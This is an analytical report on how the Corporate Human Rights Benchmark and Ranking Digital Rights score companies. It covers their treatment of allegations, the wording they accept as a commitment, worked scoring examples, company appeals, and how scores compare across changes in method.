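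The strong company has the opposite incentive. It keeps its 70 points if nobody has reported on its mines or factories, but loses 7.3 if it faces an allegation and only replies in detail. Such reports depend on local press, unions and campaigners, who must be able to connect a factory to the brand that buys from it. According to WiredGov, 55 percent of the 2022 allegations concerned companies' supply chains. By the 2026 edition, only 24 percent of companies disclosed the names and locations of their significant suppliers. A company that keeps this list secret loses a little credit elsewhere but makes allegations harder to link to it. Of two equally well-documented companies, the rule therefore favours the one that has escaped scrutiny.

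It is still better than what CHRB appears to have done at first. In the 2017 pilot, the average company scored 14.6 of the 20 points for its response to allegations, and only about 14 of the other 80 (Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, 2017). The most likely explanation is that companies without an allegation received most or all of the 20 points automatically.

CHRB then changed the theme. The published 2017 results put only 14 of 98 companies below 20 percent. With the adjustment, well over half would have scored below 20 percent, according to the Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Which Companies are Serious About Human Rights?* (2018). CHRB's 2020 method gives the 2017 average as 18 percent, down from the original 28.7, for comparison with later years. Fourteen points out of 80 is also about 18 percent, as one would expect if the new rule simply removed the theme for companies with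 no allegation.

### Short versions of the method

CHRB also has a shorter version of its method, called the core set. In 2020 it had 13 indicators worth two points each, for a maximum of 26 points. These covered what the Guiding Principles expect of companies in any industry, such as commitments, due diligence and complaints channels, but not sector practices or responses to allegations. A shorter version costs less and works for companies that the full benchmark does not cover. Researchers had already used one for national studies in Ireland, Finland and Germany in 2019.

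The version used for the 2026 ranking is longer, with 23 indicators and 65 elements, but it omits the same two themes. It also drops indicators from the themes it keeps, including those on monitoring and corrective action, on banning retaliation against people who complain, and on whether complaints channels work. The World Benchmarking Alliance says it chose high-impact indicators and saved effort by using data from its wider assessment of 2,000 companies.

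With both themes gone, the ranking depends much more on companies' descriptions of their own processes. If a company was accused of forced labour in 2025, the January 2026 scoring does not assess its response to the allegation. The company can still lose points under remedies, which includes an indicator on how it remedied harm it caused or contributed to. But a company that has identified no such harm can earn those points by describing how it would remedy it.

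### Results from 2017 to 2026

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 98 | 28.7% (later restated as 18%) | Three companies above 60% |
| 2018 | 101 | 27% | A quarter of companies below 10% |
| 2019 | About 200 | Under 25% | One company above 80% |
| 2022 | 127 | 20% in food and agriculture, the best of three sectors | 82% of companies below 30% |
| 2026 | About 100 | 64% in extractives, 58% in food and agriculture, 44% in car making | Eni first with 94.4% |

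In 2017, only BHP Billiton, Marks & Spencer and Rio Tinto scored above 60 percent, and none reached 70. All three were still in the top five a year later, when the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark (2018) reported that the gap between the leaders and the average company was growing. The 2018 average comes from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark releases 2018 ranking results on human rights performance* (2018). In 2019, companies that CHRB had assessed since 2017 averaged 31 percent, while the 100 newly added companies averaged 17 percent, which lowered the overall average. Just under half of all companies scored zero on every due diligence indicator.

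By 2022, the share of companies that scored zero on due diligence had fallen to 46 of 127, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark 2022 Insights Report* (2022). Companies scored especially poorly on supply chains. Averaged across the main risks, such as child labour and living wages, 33 percent of companies wrote requirements into supplier codes or contracts, 11 percent worked with suppliers on the problem, and 2 percent assessed how many people it affected and disclosed progress. The highest score that year was 50.3 percent, according to *Human rights benchmarking released for three key corporate sectors* by the law firm Peters & Peters.

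Eni's 94.4 is mostly not comparable with that earlier figure. WBA changed the scale, left out two themes, and chose the 2026 companies from those it had assessed before, taking the top 20 in each sector on its broader social indicators. The averages therefore describe companies that were already ahead of others in their sector. WBA reports that 80 percent of them improved on their previous result, and that car makers gained the most, at 16 percentage points.

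Five of the 2026 top ten are oil or mining companies: Eni, Rio Tinto, Repsol, Freeport-McMoRan and Newmont. They may well have better human rights systems, but WBA also scored them on a somewhat different set of indicators. Three indicators, on choosing suppliers, purchasing practices and supply chain mapping, do not apply to extractives companies, and WBA redistributes the weight of those indicators to the remaining ones. The three cover some of the practices that other industries find hardest, and WBA scored Puma, which came second, on all of them.

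All of the top ten scored at least 87.5 on remedies, but none scored above 75 on policy commitments. Puma scored 33.3 on commitments but lost only 5.3 points for it, because that theme has a weight of 8. Across the whole ranking, 75 percent of companies have boards that review their human rights strategy, up from 47 percent in the previous edition. Only 10 percent of companies assess whether their business model and strategy create human rights risks.

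## How do the scoring rules treat vague wording?

RDR and CHRB give few points for statements like "takes privacy seriously" or "strives to respect human rights", which let a company look responsible without binding itself. Both indices define what counts as a disclosure or a commitment, divide each duty into narrow questions that a company cannot answer with a general promise, and give partial or no credit when a text covers only part of what they ask. These rules work fairly well against vague promises, but much less well against weak policies that are stated precisely.

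### Which words make a commitment?

Many Ranking Digital Rights elements depend on whether a company "clearly discloses" something. The glossary defines this as explaining a policy or practice in public materials that users can easily find and understand. A privacy policy is easy to find if it is one or two clicks from the homepage or in another logical place. It is easy to understand if the company helps readers, for instance with summaries, section headings or readable sentences.

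This definition requires text that users can find and understand, but the text doesn't have to be precise. "We may share your data with our partners" is easy to find and understand, yet it tells users almost nothing. A very exact clause on page 60 of a legal document might not meet the definition. RDR can hardly apply the definition literally to its governance indicators, since it sends researchers to organisational charts and board documents that few users open.

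RDR counts a commitment as "explicit" only if the company specifically states its support for freedom of expression and privacy, so a general statement about human rights falls short. A "policy commitment" is a public statement of official policy approved at the highest levels of the company, which presumably rules out an executive's remarks in an interview. RDR sometimes accepts less specific wording. For example, a whistleblower programme can earn credit without mentioning expression or privacy if the company's commitments to both elsewhere make clear that it would accept such complaints.

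RDR also requires researchers to assume that a company never deletes user data if it does not state how long it keeps the data.

CHRB scoring depends more on the verb. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark Methodology* (2024) tells researchers to look for an explicit commitment or some form of promise, and gives examples of passing and failing wording. In the table, X stands for a right or an international standard.

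| Usually accepted | Insufficient |
|---|---|
| The company commits to respect X, or is committed to respecting the rights under X | The company strives to ensure X is respected |
| The company adheres to X, or upholds X | The company recognises the principles of X |
| The company endorses the principles enshrined in X | The company's commitments are informed by X, or based on X |
| The company's policy complies with X, or is drafted in accordance with X | The company's commitments are consistent with X |

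Some of these distinctions are easy to defend. A company that "strives" promises effort but no result, and one that "recognises" a principle has not promised to follow it. But many readers would see no difference between a policy "drafted in accordance with" a standard, which passes, and commitments "consistent with" it, which fail. The World Benchmarking Alliance repeats the list in CHRB's core set, so outside assessors who use that shorter version will make these distinctions too.

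The list only helps researchers decide whether the company has made a promise. "We are committed to respecting human rights" passes, although a worker in a supplier's factory would learn little from it. A company can also read the list and change its verb accordingly. This is easy, although its lawyers may object to a firmer promise that investors and campaigners can later hold it to. The list has a limited effect on the total score because the policy commitments theme is worth only 8 of the 100 points in the 2026 ranking.

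### How researchers ruled on one company's wording

CHRB's scorecards quote the sentences researchers relied on and give a ruling on each requirement. In the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark 2020 Company Scoresheet* (2020) for Panasonic, which scored 6.5 out of 26, several rulings depended on wording.

| What Panasonic had published | What CHRB was looking for | Ruling |
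|---|---|---|
| It "supports the fundamental principles" of the International Labour Organization's (ILO) declaration on rights at work | A commitment to those rights | Met |
| Suppliers shall let workers join a union "in accordance with local laws" | A requirement that suppliers respect the ILO's core rights | Not met |
| Suppliers' workers shall not exceed 60 hours a week including overtime, except in emergencies or unusual situations | A standard week of at most 48 hours, or respect for international standards on working hours | Not met |
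| It will immediately seek to remedy an established violation of a law or regulation | A commitment to remedy harm that it caused or contributed to | Not met |
| It received about 760 reports and requests for consultation in a year | The number of human rights complaints filed, and addressed or resolved | Not met |

Neither of the current lists of phrases includes "supports". It falls between "endorses", which passes, and "recognises", which fails, so another researcher could reasonably have rejected it.

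The other rulings concern the content of the promise. Some countries restrict unions by law, so a promise to allow them "in accordance with local laws" is weakest where workers most need it. Panasonic met the equivalent requirement for its own workers because its code of conduct provides for talks between labour and management in countries that do not permit unions. So researchers accepted a legal limit when the company explained what it would do within it. The promise on remedy probably failed because a company can harm people without breaking any law.

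The ruling on working hours is the most informative because it shows that CHRB credits exact wording only when it addresses what the requirement covers. The 60-hour figure is exact but earned nothing. Panasonic also described a programme to eliminate its own employees' overtime above 80 hours a month and have everyone leave work by 8 p.m. That is more specific than most corporate policies, but it earned nothing on this requirement either, because it gave no standard working week and did not commit the company to the ILO's conventions on working hours.

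These are rulings on a single company, and they don't show whether researchers were equally strict with the others.

### Dividing a duty into questions

A promise with the right verb still earns little credit, because both raters ask about the details separately. For the earlier example, "We may share your data with our partners," RDR asks whether the company shares each type of user information, what types of third parties receive it, and the names of all those third parties. Specifying "advertisers and payment processors" would help with the question about types, but the company would have to publish a list to answer the question about names.

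CHRB's elements have a similar effect. The World Benchmarking Alliance places eight of the 65 elements in the 2026 ranking in the theme on policy commitments. To meet 39 of the 65, a company must describe something, such as how it trains managers or tracks whether its actions have worked, so promising to have a process is not enough.

Many American companies earn decent marks for their commitments in WBA's benchmarks, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us*, but many, including Coca-Cola, Nordstrom and Intel, score "unmet" on implementation indicators.

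In 2026, Ranking Digital Rights found that nearly all of the 12 telecommunications companies had published human rights commitments or basic principles on AI, but it judged most of these to be "high-level and non-binding". Only a few companies gave concrete information about internal oversight, their policies for developing AI, or whether customers could keep their data from being used to develop algorithmic systems. A published principle can earn credit on the one element about a commitment to human rights in algorithmic systems, but not on the eight elements about whether the company assesses the risks of those systems, who considers the results and whether an outside party assures the assessments. This probably explains much of the industry's low average on algorithmic systems.

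### One duty, two sentences

The effect is easiest to see in two sentences about a company's duty to find out how its business might harm people's rights. The sentences and the phone maker that publishes them are invented, but both indices cover phone makers.

Vague: "We strive to respect human rights and take them into account wherever we do business."

An example of exact wording is "Every January, our human rights team interviews workers at our sites and our suppliers' factories to identify and assess the risks to them. The team also assesses how our products and local laws affect users' privacy and freedom of expression in each country where we operate. It presents the results to our executive committee, which uses them to plan the year."

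The closest Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) indicator covers the assessment of government regulation and has 11 elements. The scores below apply the 2020 wording of the RDR indicators.

| RDR elements | Vague sentence | Exact sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses how local laws affect expression, and privacy (2 elements) | 0, 0 | 100, 100 |
| Assesses risks of existing products to expression, and to privacy (2) | 0, 0 | 100, 100 |
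| Assesses risks of new products or markets to expression, and to privacy (2) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Evaluates further when an assessment raises concerns | 0 | 0 |
| Executives or directors consider the results | 0 | 100 |
| Assesses on a regular schedule | 0 | 100 |
| An outside party assures the assessments, and has accreditation (2) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Indicator score** | **0** | **54.5** |

CHRB has two indicators on this duty, one on identifying risks and one on assessing them. Each has four elements and is worth 5 points in the 2026 ranking.

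| CHRB elements | Vague sentence | Exact sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Describes how it identifies risks in its own operations | Unmet | Met |
| Describes how it identifies risks in its supply chain | Unmet | Met |
| Involves affected people and human rights experts in identifying risks | Unmet | Met |
| New countries, partners, problems or conflicts trigger the process | Unmet | Unmet |
| Describes how it assesses risks in its own operations, and names the most important ones | Unmet | Unmet |
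| Describes how it assesses risks in its supply chain | Unmet | Met |
| Publishes the results | Unmet | Unmet |
| Involves affected people in assessing risks | Unmet | Met |
| **Points out of 10** | **0** | **6.25** |

If the company changed "strive to respect" to "are committed to respecting", the vague sentence would earn 2 points for a general commitment in the 2026 CHRB ranking, but still nothing in the second table. The change would help less in RDR's index because the sentence doesn't mention privacy or expression.

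A detail earns credit only if the rater has a question about it. The regular schedule is worth 9 points on the RDR indicator, but none of these CHRB elements requires one. The interviews with workers count toward two CHRB elements but not toward the RDR indicator. Companies that follow the scores will therefore tend to become more precise about the subjects each rater scores, but the scores give them no reason to be precise about anything else.

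Both sentences could describe the same work. *Documenting Business Respect for Human Rights* (2020), which used CHRB's core indicators to study Danish companies, therefore presents its results as a measure of the companies' documentation and "not their actual behaviour".

### How much judgement does "partial" require?

RDR gives half credit to a text that answers only part of an element. Suppose a company writes, "We will tell you about important changes to how we develop our algorithms." RDR has four elements on such changes: whether the company directly notifies users of all changes, how it does so, how long before the change takes effect, and whether it keeps a public archive or log of changes. "Important changes" is narrower than "all changes", so the sentence earns at most a "partial" on notification and nothing on the other three, for a score of at most 12.5 out of 100. "We will email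 every user 30 days before any change to this policy takes effect" would score 75, and a public archive would raise the score to 100.

Researchers could disagree even about the 12.5. RDR asks for direct notification, such as an email or a text message, but "we will tell you" might mean a post on a company blog, so one researcher could give a "partial" and another a "no". The vague sentence about human rights raises the same problem. A generous researcher might treat "take them into account" as a partial answer to the four elements on laws and existing products, which would raise the indicator score from 0 to 18.

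A single decision of this kind hardly affects a company's total. Changing one element of an 11-element indicator from "partial" to "yes" adds less than 0.1 points. A consistent tendency to choose one answer matters more. If a fifth of a company's answers were on the borderline between "partial" and "yes", spread evenly across the indicators, a researcher who always chose "yes" would give the company a total ten points higher than one who always chose "partial". That difference could move a company in the middle of the 2026 ranking up several places.

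RDR's horizontal reviews should catch much of this, but they can't show whether an outsider applying the same definitions would make the same judgments.

CHRB's researchers no longer give half credit, but they must still decide how much a company has to write before it has "described" a process. A strict researcher might well say that one sentence, even the long one above, is too short to describe anything. Each decision also affects a company's score more than in RDR's index, since each element in the table above is worth 1.25 points of the company's total.

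Neither Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) nor the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark appears to have published how often its researchers agree, on partial credit or anything else. A figure from RDR's existing process would overstate agreement, because the second researcher sees the first one's answers. A proper test would have two people score the same documents independently.

Appeals provide some indirect evidence. Companies can appeal a CHRB score if they believe researchers made a scoring error or misinterpreted information, and the World Benchmarking Alliance's *2022 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark data set* (2022) suggests that 19 of the 127 companies did so after that year's edition. The number of appeals is a poor substitute for an agreement figure, because a company has no reason to appeal a reading that was too generous.

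### Exact policies can still be weak

The company that emails its users 30 days before a change would get the same credit for emailing them one hour before. RDR asks it to disclose the time frame, and sets no minimum. The rules described so far mostly reward specificity, which is how exactly a text states who will do what, when and under which conditions. Stringency, meaning how much the text requires of the company, is a separate quality, and a policy can have either one without the other. Four invented sentences about user data show the combinations:

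| Invented sentence | Specific? | Stringent? | Likely result under RDR's elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We keep your information for as long as we need it." | No | No | No credit for disclosing how long it keeps data |
| "We delete all of your information ten years after you close your account." | Yes | No | Full credit for deletion and for giving a time frame |
| "We collect only the information that is directly relevant and necessary for our service." | No | Yes | Full credit for limiting collection |
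| "We delete all of your information within 30 days after you close your account." | Yes | Yes | Full credit for deletion and for giving a time frame |

Read literally, the elements on deletion give the ten-year policy the same score as the 30-day policy, although the 30-day policy is far better for users. The sentence about collection sounds strict and repeats RDR's wording almost exactly, but the company decides what is "necessary", so an outsider could hardly ever show that the company had broken its promise.

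Many RDR elements give credit for a clear answer whatever the answer is. One gives credit to a company that clearly discloses that it may share user information with governments. Another covers whether a company uses people's information to develop algorithmic systems by default, "or not", so a company that clearly says it does should get full credit. RDR treats exceptions the same way, asking companies to disclose when they might not tell users about third-party demands for their data. A company could list criminal investigations, national security cases, and any case where notification would be "operationally impractical". The third exception could cover almost anything, but the list might still earn full marks on that element. A developer's AI safety framework could contain a similar list of cases in which the developer may release a model without the usual safeguards.

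Other elements do reward restraint. In P7, the indicator on users' control over their information, one element gives credit only if the company discloses that targeted advertising is off by default. A company that clearly explains that its targeted advertising is on by default gets no credit, and to earn any it would have to change the product and probably give up revenue. Elsewhere, Ranking Digital Rights asks companies to commit to pushing back on inappropriate or overbroad government demands, and asks makers of mobile operating systems to commit to at least five years of security updates. The update commitment is stringent and specific, and anyone with an old phone can check whether the company has kept it.

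The same indicator has a weaker element on advertising, which requires only that users have options to control how the company uses their information for targeted ads. RDR counts an opt-out as control, though it acknowledges that many privacy advocates accept only an opt-in. In 2026, most of the 12 telecommunications companies offered an opt-out from targeted advertising, so they could earn credit while still targeting customers who never found the setting.

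CHRB's elements vary in the same way. The limits of 48 and 60 hours a week are strict, which is why Panasonic's exact but incomplete figures failed. But the element on complaints procedures requires timescales and sets no maximum, so a company that takes two years to answer a complaint could meet it by publishing that timescale.

It is reasonable to give some credit to a weak policy that is clearly worded. A customer who knows that a company keeps data for ten years can choose another service, a campaigner can compare the company with its competitors, and a regulator can check whether it deletes the data on time. If companies lost points for being open about bad practices, they would have a reason to go back to vague language. However, both raters add credit for clarity and restraint into one total. Two companies with a score of 45 may therefore treat their users very differently, and a reader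 has to check the individual elements to find out.

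## What say does a company have in its own score?

A company cannot opt out of either index. RDR and CHRB decide which companies to score and then notify them. Each company sees a draft of its results and can object before publication, but the rater makes the final decision. With few exceptions, only public documents can change a score, so a company has the most influence if, before the research begins, it publishes the information the rater looks for.

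### A cycle at Ranking Digital Rights

Before its researchers start, Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) writes to every company it plans to score to explain the process and timeline. It also announces a cutoff date well in advance and ignores anything a company publishes after that date. For the 2020 edition, RDR notified all 26 companies and considered policies that were active between 9 February 2019 and 15 September 2020, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 RDR Index methodology* (2020).

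RDR next contacts the company after the first horizontal review, when staff send it the draft results. The company can reply with written comments and further documents, and RDR often arranges a call or meeting to discuss the findings or the method. Staff review all comments that arrive by the deadline and decide whether to change any answers.

Suppose the draft lists "no disclosure found" for training employees on privacy. If the company described its training on its website before the cutoff, it can send the link and get credit. A description available only on the staff intranet doesn't count, and publishing it after the cutoff would help only in the next edition.

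Companies have also had some say over the questions. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Work*, RDR invited companies to comment on drafts of its original method. RDR also discusses final results with them, but its description of the research process doesn't include a formal appeal.

### A cycle at the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark

The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark (CHRB) gives companies more opportunity to improve their documents during the cycle. Under its 2020 method, the year began with a disclosure phase, in which companies could update their websites and reports and tell researchers about new publications. They could also post statements on CHRB's public Disclosure Platform. Researchers then sent each company a draft scorecard with any outstanding questions, and the platform reopened. At this stage, a company could earn credit for documents that had not been public in the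 first phase. It could also avoid losing points for not addressing a standard risk of its industry if it gave a good enough explanation of why the risk did not apply to it.

According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark 2023 Insights Report* (2023), researchers based their draft assessments on documents that were public by 1 February 2023, but companies could cite new ones until the feedback deadlines in June and July. The results came out in November. A company that saw in May that it had no policy on remedy could write one, publish it and get credit the same year.

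The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) now shares draft assessments with companies through a secure online portal. Companies reviewed their drafts for the 2026 ranking between July and November 2025. After the ranking was published in January, they had until 13 February to appeal. WBA's *Appeals process for the 2026 benchmark results* allows an appeal if WBA overlooked public information or miscalculated the score. The company must name the indicator or element, supply evidence and explain why it wants a new score. According to WBA's *Company engagement process*, a company that did not respond to its draft cannot appeal and must wait for the next cycle.

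The World Benchmarking Alliance published more detailed rules for appeals against the 2023 results:

- A company could appeal on at most ten indicators, and only on those it had commented on in the draft.
- It could not submit new evidence.
- If it had not commented, it could appeal only against obvious errors, such as a wrong total.
- The appeal had to be capable of changing the score by at least two points or moving the company into another performance band. WBA's staff dealt with smaller complaints themselves.

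The threshold spared the volunteers on the appeals committee, but it would also exclude some real mistakes. In the 2026 ranking, one wrong answer on due diligence can cost 1.25 points, which would not be enough by itself. (WBA's notice for 2026 doesn't mention a threshold.)

The committee had three members in 2023, and its decision was final. One worked for WBA. Another, Peter Webster, ran the EIRIS Foundation, which had helped to found CHRB, and he also co-chaired the committee responsible for CHRB's method. The third was Nadia Bernaz, a law professor at Wageningen University. So the committee was more independent than the researchers who had set the scores, but two of its members had close ties to the benchmark.

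### Only public documents count

Neither rater normally gives credit for what a company tells it in private. CHRB makes an exception in its theme on serious allegations, where researchers also use outside sources and occasionally unpublished evidence. Macy's, the American department store chain, told the *Financial Times* that it had been unable to take part in the first benchmark but was open to another discussion. In 2018 the Institute for Human Rights and Business welcomed this but thought that it partly missed the point, because "there are no points for talking to the team". Macy's could raise its score without speaking to a researcher, by meeting the standards and showing publicly that it did.

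The rule lets anyone check a score. A reader who doubts that a company deserves credit for board oversight can read the board charter, and a competitor can compare that charter with its own. If the rater gave credit based on a phone call, both would have to trust the rater's account of the call.

The rule also turns private assurances into public ones. A manager might tell researchers that the board reviews privacy risks every quarter. To get credit for this, the company has to publish it, and employees, customers and regulators can then hold the company to it. Some raters of AI developers also use surveys or reports that the developers prepare for them.

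The drawback is that a company gets no credit for good practices it does not describe. Some companies in CHRB's first ranking believed it did not reflect their actual conduct, and the institute expected them to publish more before the next ranking.

On balance, the rule seems right for a public ranking, because a company can correct an undeserved zero by publishing a page of text, while outsiders have no way to correct a score based on a private assurance.

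### What happens to a late document?

X, formerly Twitter, published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023. Such reports give figures on the content a company removes and the demands it receives from governments. X released a new one in September 2024, after the August cutoff for the 2025 index, so Ranking Digital Rights did not consider it, according to a footnote in its *Score changes since 2022* (2025). The missing reports contributed to a 14.6-point fall in X's total score, but so did changes that the late report could hardly have reversed. For instance, X had stopped disclosing who oversees the protection of human rights.

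X's score was therefore accurate for August 2024 but out of date when readers saw it in 2025. The delay matters because RDR had last scored the platforms in 2022, and a company that misses the cutoff may wait years for the next edition. But researchers need a fixed set of documents to compare companies consistently, and X knew the date in advance. A note about the late report, like RDR's footnote, informs readers without changing the score, though it would be more useful next to the score.

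CHRB's later deadline avoids some of this problem but creates others. A policy that a company writes in May and gets credit for in November can hardly have changed much in its suppliers' factories. Companies that respond to their draft assessments can also get credit for documents from June, while researchers may judge a competitor that doesn't respond on what it had published by February.

A company also has to keep publishing to keep its points, because documents can be too old to count. In 2025, Ranking Digital Rights considered some of Meta's disclosures on the effects of targeted advertising outdated because the company's last civil rights audit report was from 2020. Microsoft had not updated its report on its main human rights issues since 2017.

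### Information too sensitive to publish

Some information could do harm if a company published it. An assessment of a new market might record which government demands the company expects to resist, or which of its local staff the police could arrest. RDR deals with this in G4, its five indicators on risk assessments, by asking the company to disclose that it carries out these assessments and what they cover, but not their detailed results. The five indicators cover government regulation, the enforcement of the company's own rules, targeted advertising, algorithmic systems and zero-rating.

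Of the 14 platforms RDR scored in 2025, only Alphabet disclosed that it was assessing the effects of its targeted advertising. The evidence was a civil rights audit that covered content moderation on Google's advertising platforms. RDR found the disclosure limited and could not tell whether the audit was part of a systematic process.

The weakness of RDR's approach is that readers learn an assessment took place but cannot judge how thorough it was or what it found. A company that found a serious problem and ignored it could publish the same description as one that found nothing wrong. RDR partly makes up for this by asking whether an accredited outside party assures the assessments, since that party may be able to read material that the public cannot.

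CHRB's standard is more demanding. In the 2026 ranking, the World Benchmarking Alliance gives 1.25 points to companies that publish the results of their assessments, which they may aggregate across operations and locations. A mining company could report that it found a risk of forced eviction at three of its 20 sites without naming them. Leaving out the names protects people at the sites, and investors still learn that the problem exists. Aggregation could also hide one very dangerous mine among 19 safe ones. Even so, aggregated results are much more informative than a statement that the company carried out an assessment, and most companies could probably publish them safely.

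### How many companies take part?

CHRB's engagement rates are available for several editions. The 2019 figure comes from the law firm White & Case (2020).

| CHRB edition | Companies that engaged with the draft or review process |
|---|---|
| 2017 | About half of 98 |
| 2019 | Two thirds of about 200 |
| 2023, apparel | 51% of 55 |
| 2023, extractives | 53% of 55 |

The samples differ, so the table doesn't show a clear trend. Future rates may be even harder to compare, because WBA now counts a company as engaged if it opens the review portal. WBA points out that a company may read its draft and have nothing to add, but this definition groups a company that only opened the portal with one that disputed 20 answers.

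By April 2018, a substantial minority of the companies in the first ranking, 28 in all, had answered neither CHRB nor the investors who wrote to them about their results. All of them ranked near the bottom. Companies that ignore human rights may also ignore questions about them, or these companies may have scored badly partly because they didn't correct their draft assessments.

RDR does not appear to publish an engagement rate, but Access Now's *Stepping up to the challenge* gives a rough indication of how often companies respond. Access Now, a digital rights group, wrote to all 24 companies in RDR's 2019 edition and asked each for one improvement. Only ten had publicly replied when it reported on the campaign. The scores were already final, however, and companies have a stronger reason to answer a rater that can still change the result.

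Neither rater seems to have published how many scores changed after company feedback, or by how much. WBA says only that feedback sometimes leads to changes, including to scores. These numbers would be the best measure of how much influence companies have, and both raters could presumably calculate them from their draft and final results.

### Does engagement distort the scores?

Companies look for mistakes that lower their scores and have little reason to report mistakes in their favour. Suppose researchers misread ten of the 65 elements in CHRB's 2026 ranking, five in a company's favour and five against it. If the elements are of average weight, the errors roughly cancel out, but correcting only the five that hurt the company would leave its score about eight points too high. Unions or users' groups might report the other five, but the published procedures provide for sending drafts only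 to the companies. RDR's second horizontal review should catch some overly generous answers.

Companies can also learn to write for the index. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark (2018) reported that consultancies and law firms noticed a distinct spike in requests for help with human rights after its first ranking. The chocolate maker Hershey reported that in 2023 it considered gaps "identified by raters and rankers" while designing its programmes, and it updated its human rights policy the same year. Raters hope companies will fill real gaps, but a consultant could also help a company add the missing phrases and change little else.

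The World Benchmarking Alliance's *The state of play on business and human rights* (2024) presents engagement as a benefit. Of the companies that improved fastest between 2018 and 2023, 90 percent had answered CHRB's research queries at least twice. This is weak evidence that engagement causes improvement, since companies that already want to improve are more likely to answer. WBA also measured improvement by counting how many more CHRB requirements a company met, so a company that had only learned what to publish would count as improving.

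Large companies may have an advantage because they can spare staff to review a draft line by line. WBA found no meaningful correlation between how fast a company improved and its revenue or number of employees. This is somewhat reassuring, but larger companies could still have had higher scores from the start. Nearly all the companies in the benchmark are very large, so the finding is weak evidence about a firm with a few hundred employees.

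Close contact with companies could make raters more lenient. GlobalCapital's *Human rights*, a financial press article, noted during the research for the 2018 edition that "companies can still haggle". A researcher who has dealt with the same manager over several editions may find it harder to refuse partial credit in a borderline case. The public-documents rule limits this, because the researcher must justify the credit with a text that competitors can also read. RDR's second horizontal review, after company feedback, also makes it harder to favour one company.

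Funding would give companies more direct influence, but RDR accepts no money from the companies it scores. Ranking Digital Rights' *Acknowledgments* (2025) lists the Ford Foundation, Democracy Fund and Omidyar Network as funders of that year's platform edition.

When Ranking Digital Rights became independent in April 2026, it said it would welcome dialogue with companies on the understanding that its role was to "advance accountability, not facilitate transparency washing". Transparency washing means publishing information to look open while revealing little that matters. This was a statement of intent, and the safeguards above do more to prevent favouritism than transparency washing, since companies can do the latter through public documents. The best protection is probably to ask for information that is hard to supply through careful wording alone, such as how many government demands for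 user data a company received and how many it complied with. About half of the platforms in the 2025 index published no such figures.

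## Can scores be compared after the method changes?

Totals from before and after a large revision can't be compared directly, but answers to questions that stayed the same can. RDR changed its questions most in 2020, when most companies' totals fell even though nearly all of them improved on the unchanged questions. CHRB has changed its questions, scale and weights several times since 2019, which makes its long-term trends harder to interpret.

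### How RDR's list of indicators grew

RDR's 2015 index had 31 indicators. Most were checklists, some required choosing one of several set answers, and a few used an if/then rule. Under that rule, a company that met standard A got full credit, while one that met only the alternative, B, could get at most 80 percent. So a score of 80 could mean that a company had met four of five checklist items or that it had fully met the alternative standard.

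Ranking Digital Rights' *Summary of revisions to the 2017 Corporate Accountability Index research methodology* (2016) explains how the 2017 index turned every indicator into a checklist. RDR also split some things it had scored together, such as prepaid and postpaid mobile. In 2015, companies often got partial credit for the combined service because their disclosure was adequate for only one of them. On today's point scale, separate scoring gives 100 and 0 instead of a single 50. The average is the same, but readers can see which customers the policy leaves out.

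The 2017 Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) index had 35 indicators. RDR promised that later revisions would be narrower, so that results would stay comparable from year to year, and it kept this promise for two editions. The 2018 index used the same method for the same 22 companies, and RDR's *Year-on-year comparison 2019* reports limited changes to two indicators.

By then RDR had decided that the list missed a major source of harm. Ranking Digital Rights' *The RDR Standards Story* attributes the problem to a business model that relies on collecting people's data to target advertisements, and no longer only to poor security or negligence. In January 2019 RDR began a revision to cover targeted advertising and algorithmic systems, and to add Amazon and Alibaba to the ranking. The number of indicators rose from 35 to 58.

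RDR took feedback from more than 90 experts and published draft indicators in October 2019. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Transparency and Accountability Standards for Online Platforms* (2020), RDR then tested the indicators on a few American platforms and European telecommunications companies and published the results in March 2020. It released a full draft of the method in April, consulted again, and finalized it in June.

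A pilot can show whether researchers can find the documents a question calls for and whether they agree on what counts. This one could show little about how the questions would work for companies in China, Russia or the Middle East, which RDR also ranks. Companies had fair warning, since the draft indicators came out 11 months before the cutoff date of 15 September 2020, but few made use of it. Only Telefónica and Vodafone, of the 26 companies, published an explicit commitment to human rights in their use of AI, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Key findings*.

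In 2022 RDR kept the 2020 indicators but split the index into one edition for platforms and another for telecommunications companies. Readers had found 26 companies too many to take in at once, and RDR struggled to find the resources for a report of that size every year. The split doesn't affect comparisons of a company's scores over time, but it makes platforms harder to compare with telecommunications companies because the latest two editions have cutoff dates a year apart.

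### Indicator families

RDR keeps old results usable mainly through indicator families, which group an old indicator with new ones on the same issue. For example, indicator G6 in 2019 covered whether users who believe that a company has violated their rights can get a clear and predictable remedy. For 2020, RDR also wanted to assess how platforms handle appeals from users whose posts they have removed, so it kept the old indicator as G6a and put the new questions in G6b (Ranking Digital Rights, 2020).

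Suppose a platform scored 60 on G6 in 2019, had no appeals process, and has changed nothing since. If RDR had added the new questions about appeals to G6, the platform's score would have dropped, and readers could have thought its complaints process had become worse. RDR instead split G6 into a family of two indicators, so the platform scores 60 on G6a and 0 on G6b. Readers can compare the G6 and G6a scores to see whether the complaints process changed.

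G6 was one of the indicators that RDR revised in 2019, so an unbroken comparison for G6a can go back only one edition before 2020.

Families also don't keep total scores comparable, because every indicator in a family counts towards the total. Human rights due diligence went from one indicator out of 35 to five out of 58, so its share of the total rose from about 3 to about 9 percent for a company to which all the indicators apply. RDR classes the introduction of families as a structural revision, which leaves the evaluation standards unchanged. Each old question is still judged by the same standard, but a company's total can change because some subjects now count for more.

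### The break between 2019 and 2020

Vodafone's totals, from Ranking Digital Rights, show the effect of the new list:

| Edition | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone's total | 48% | 52% | 52% | 42% | 41% | 39% |

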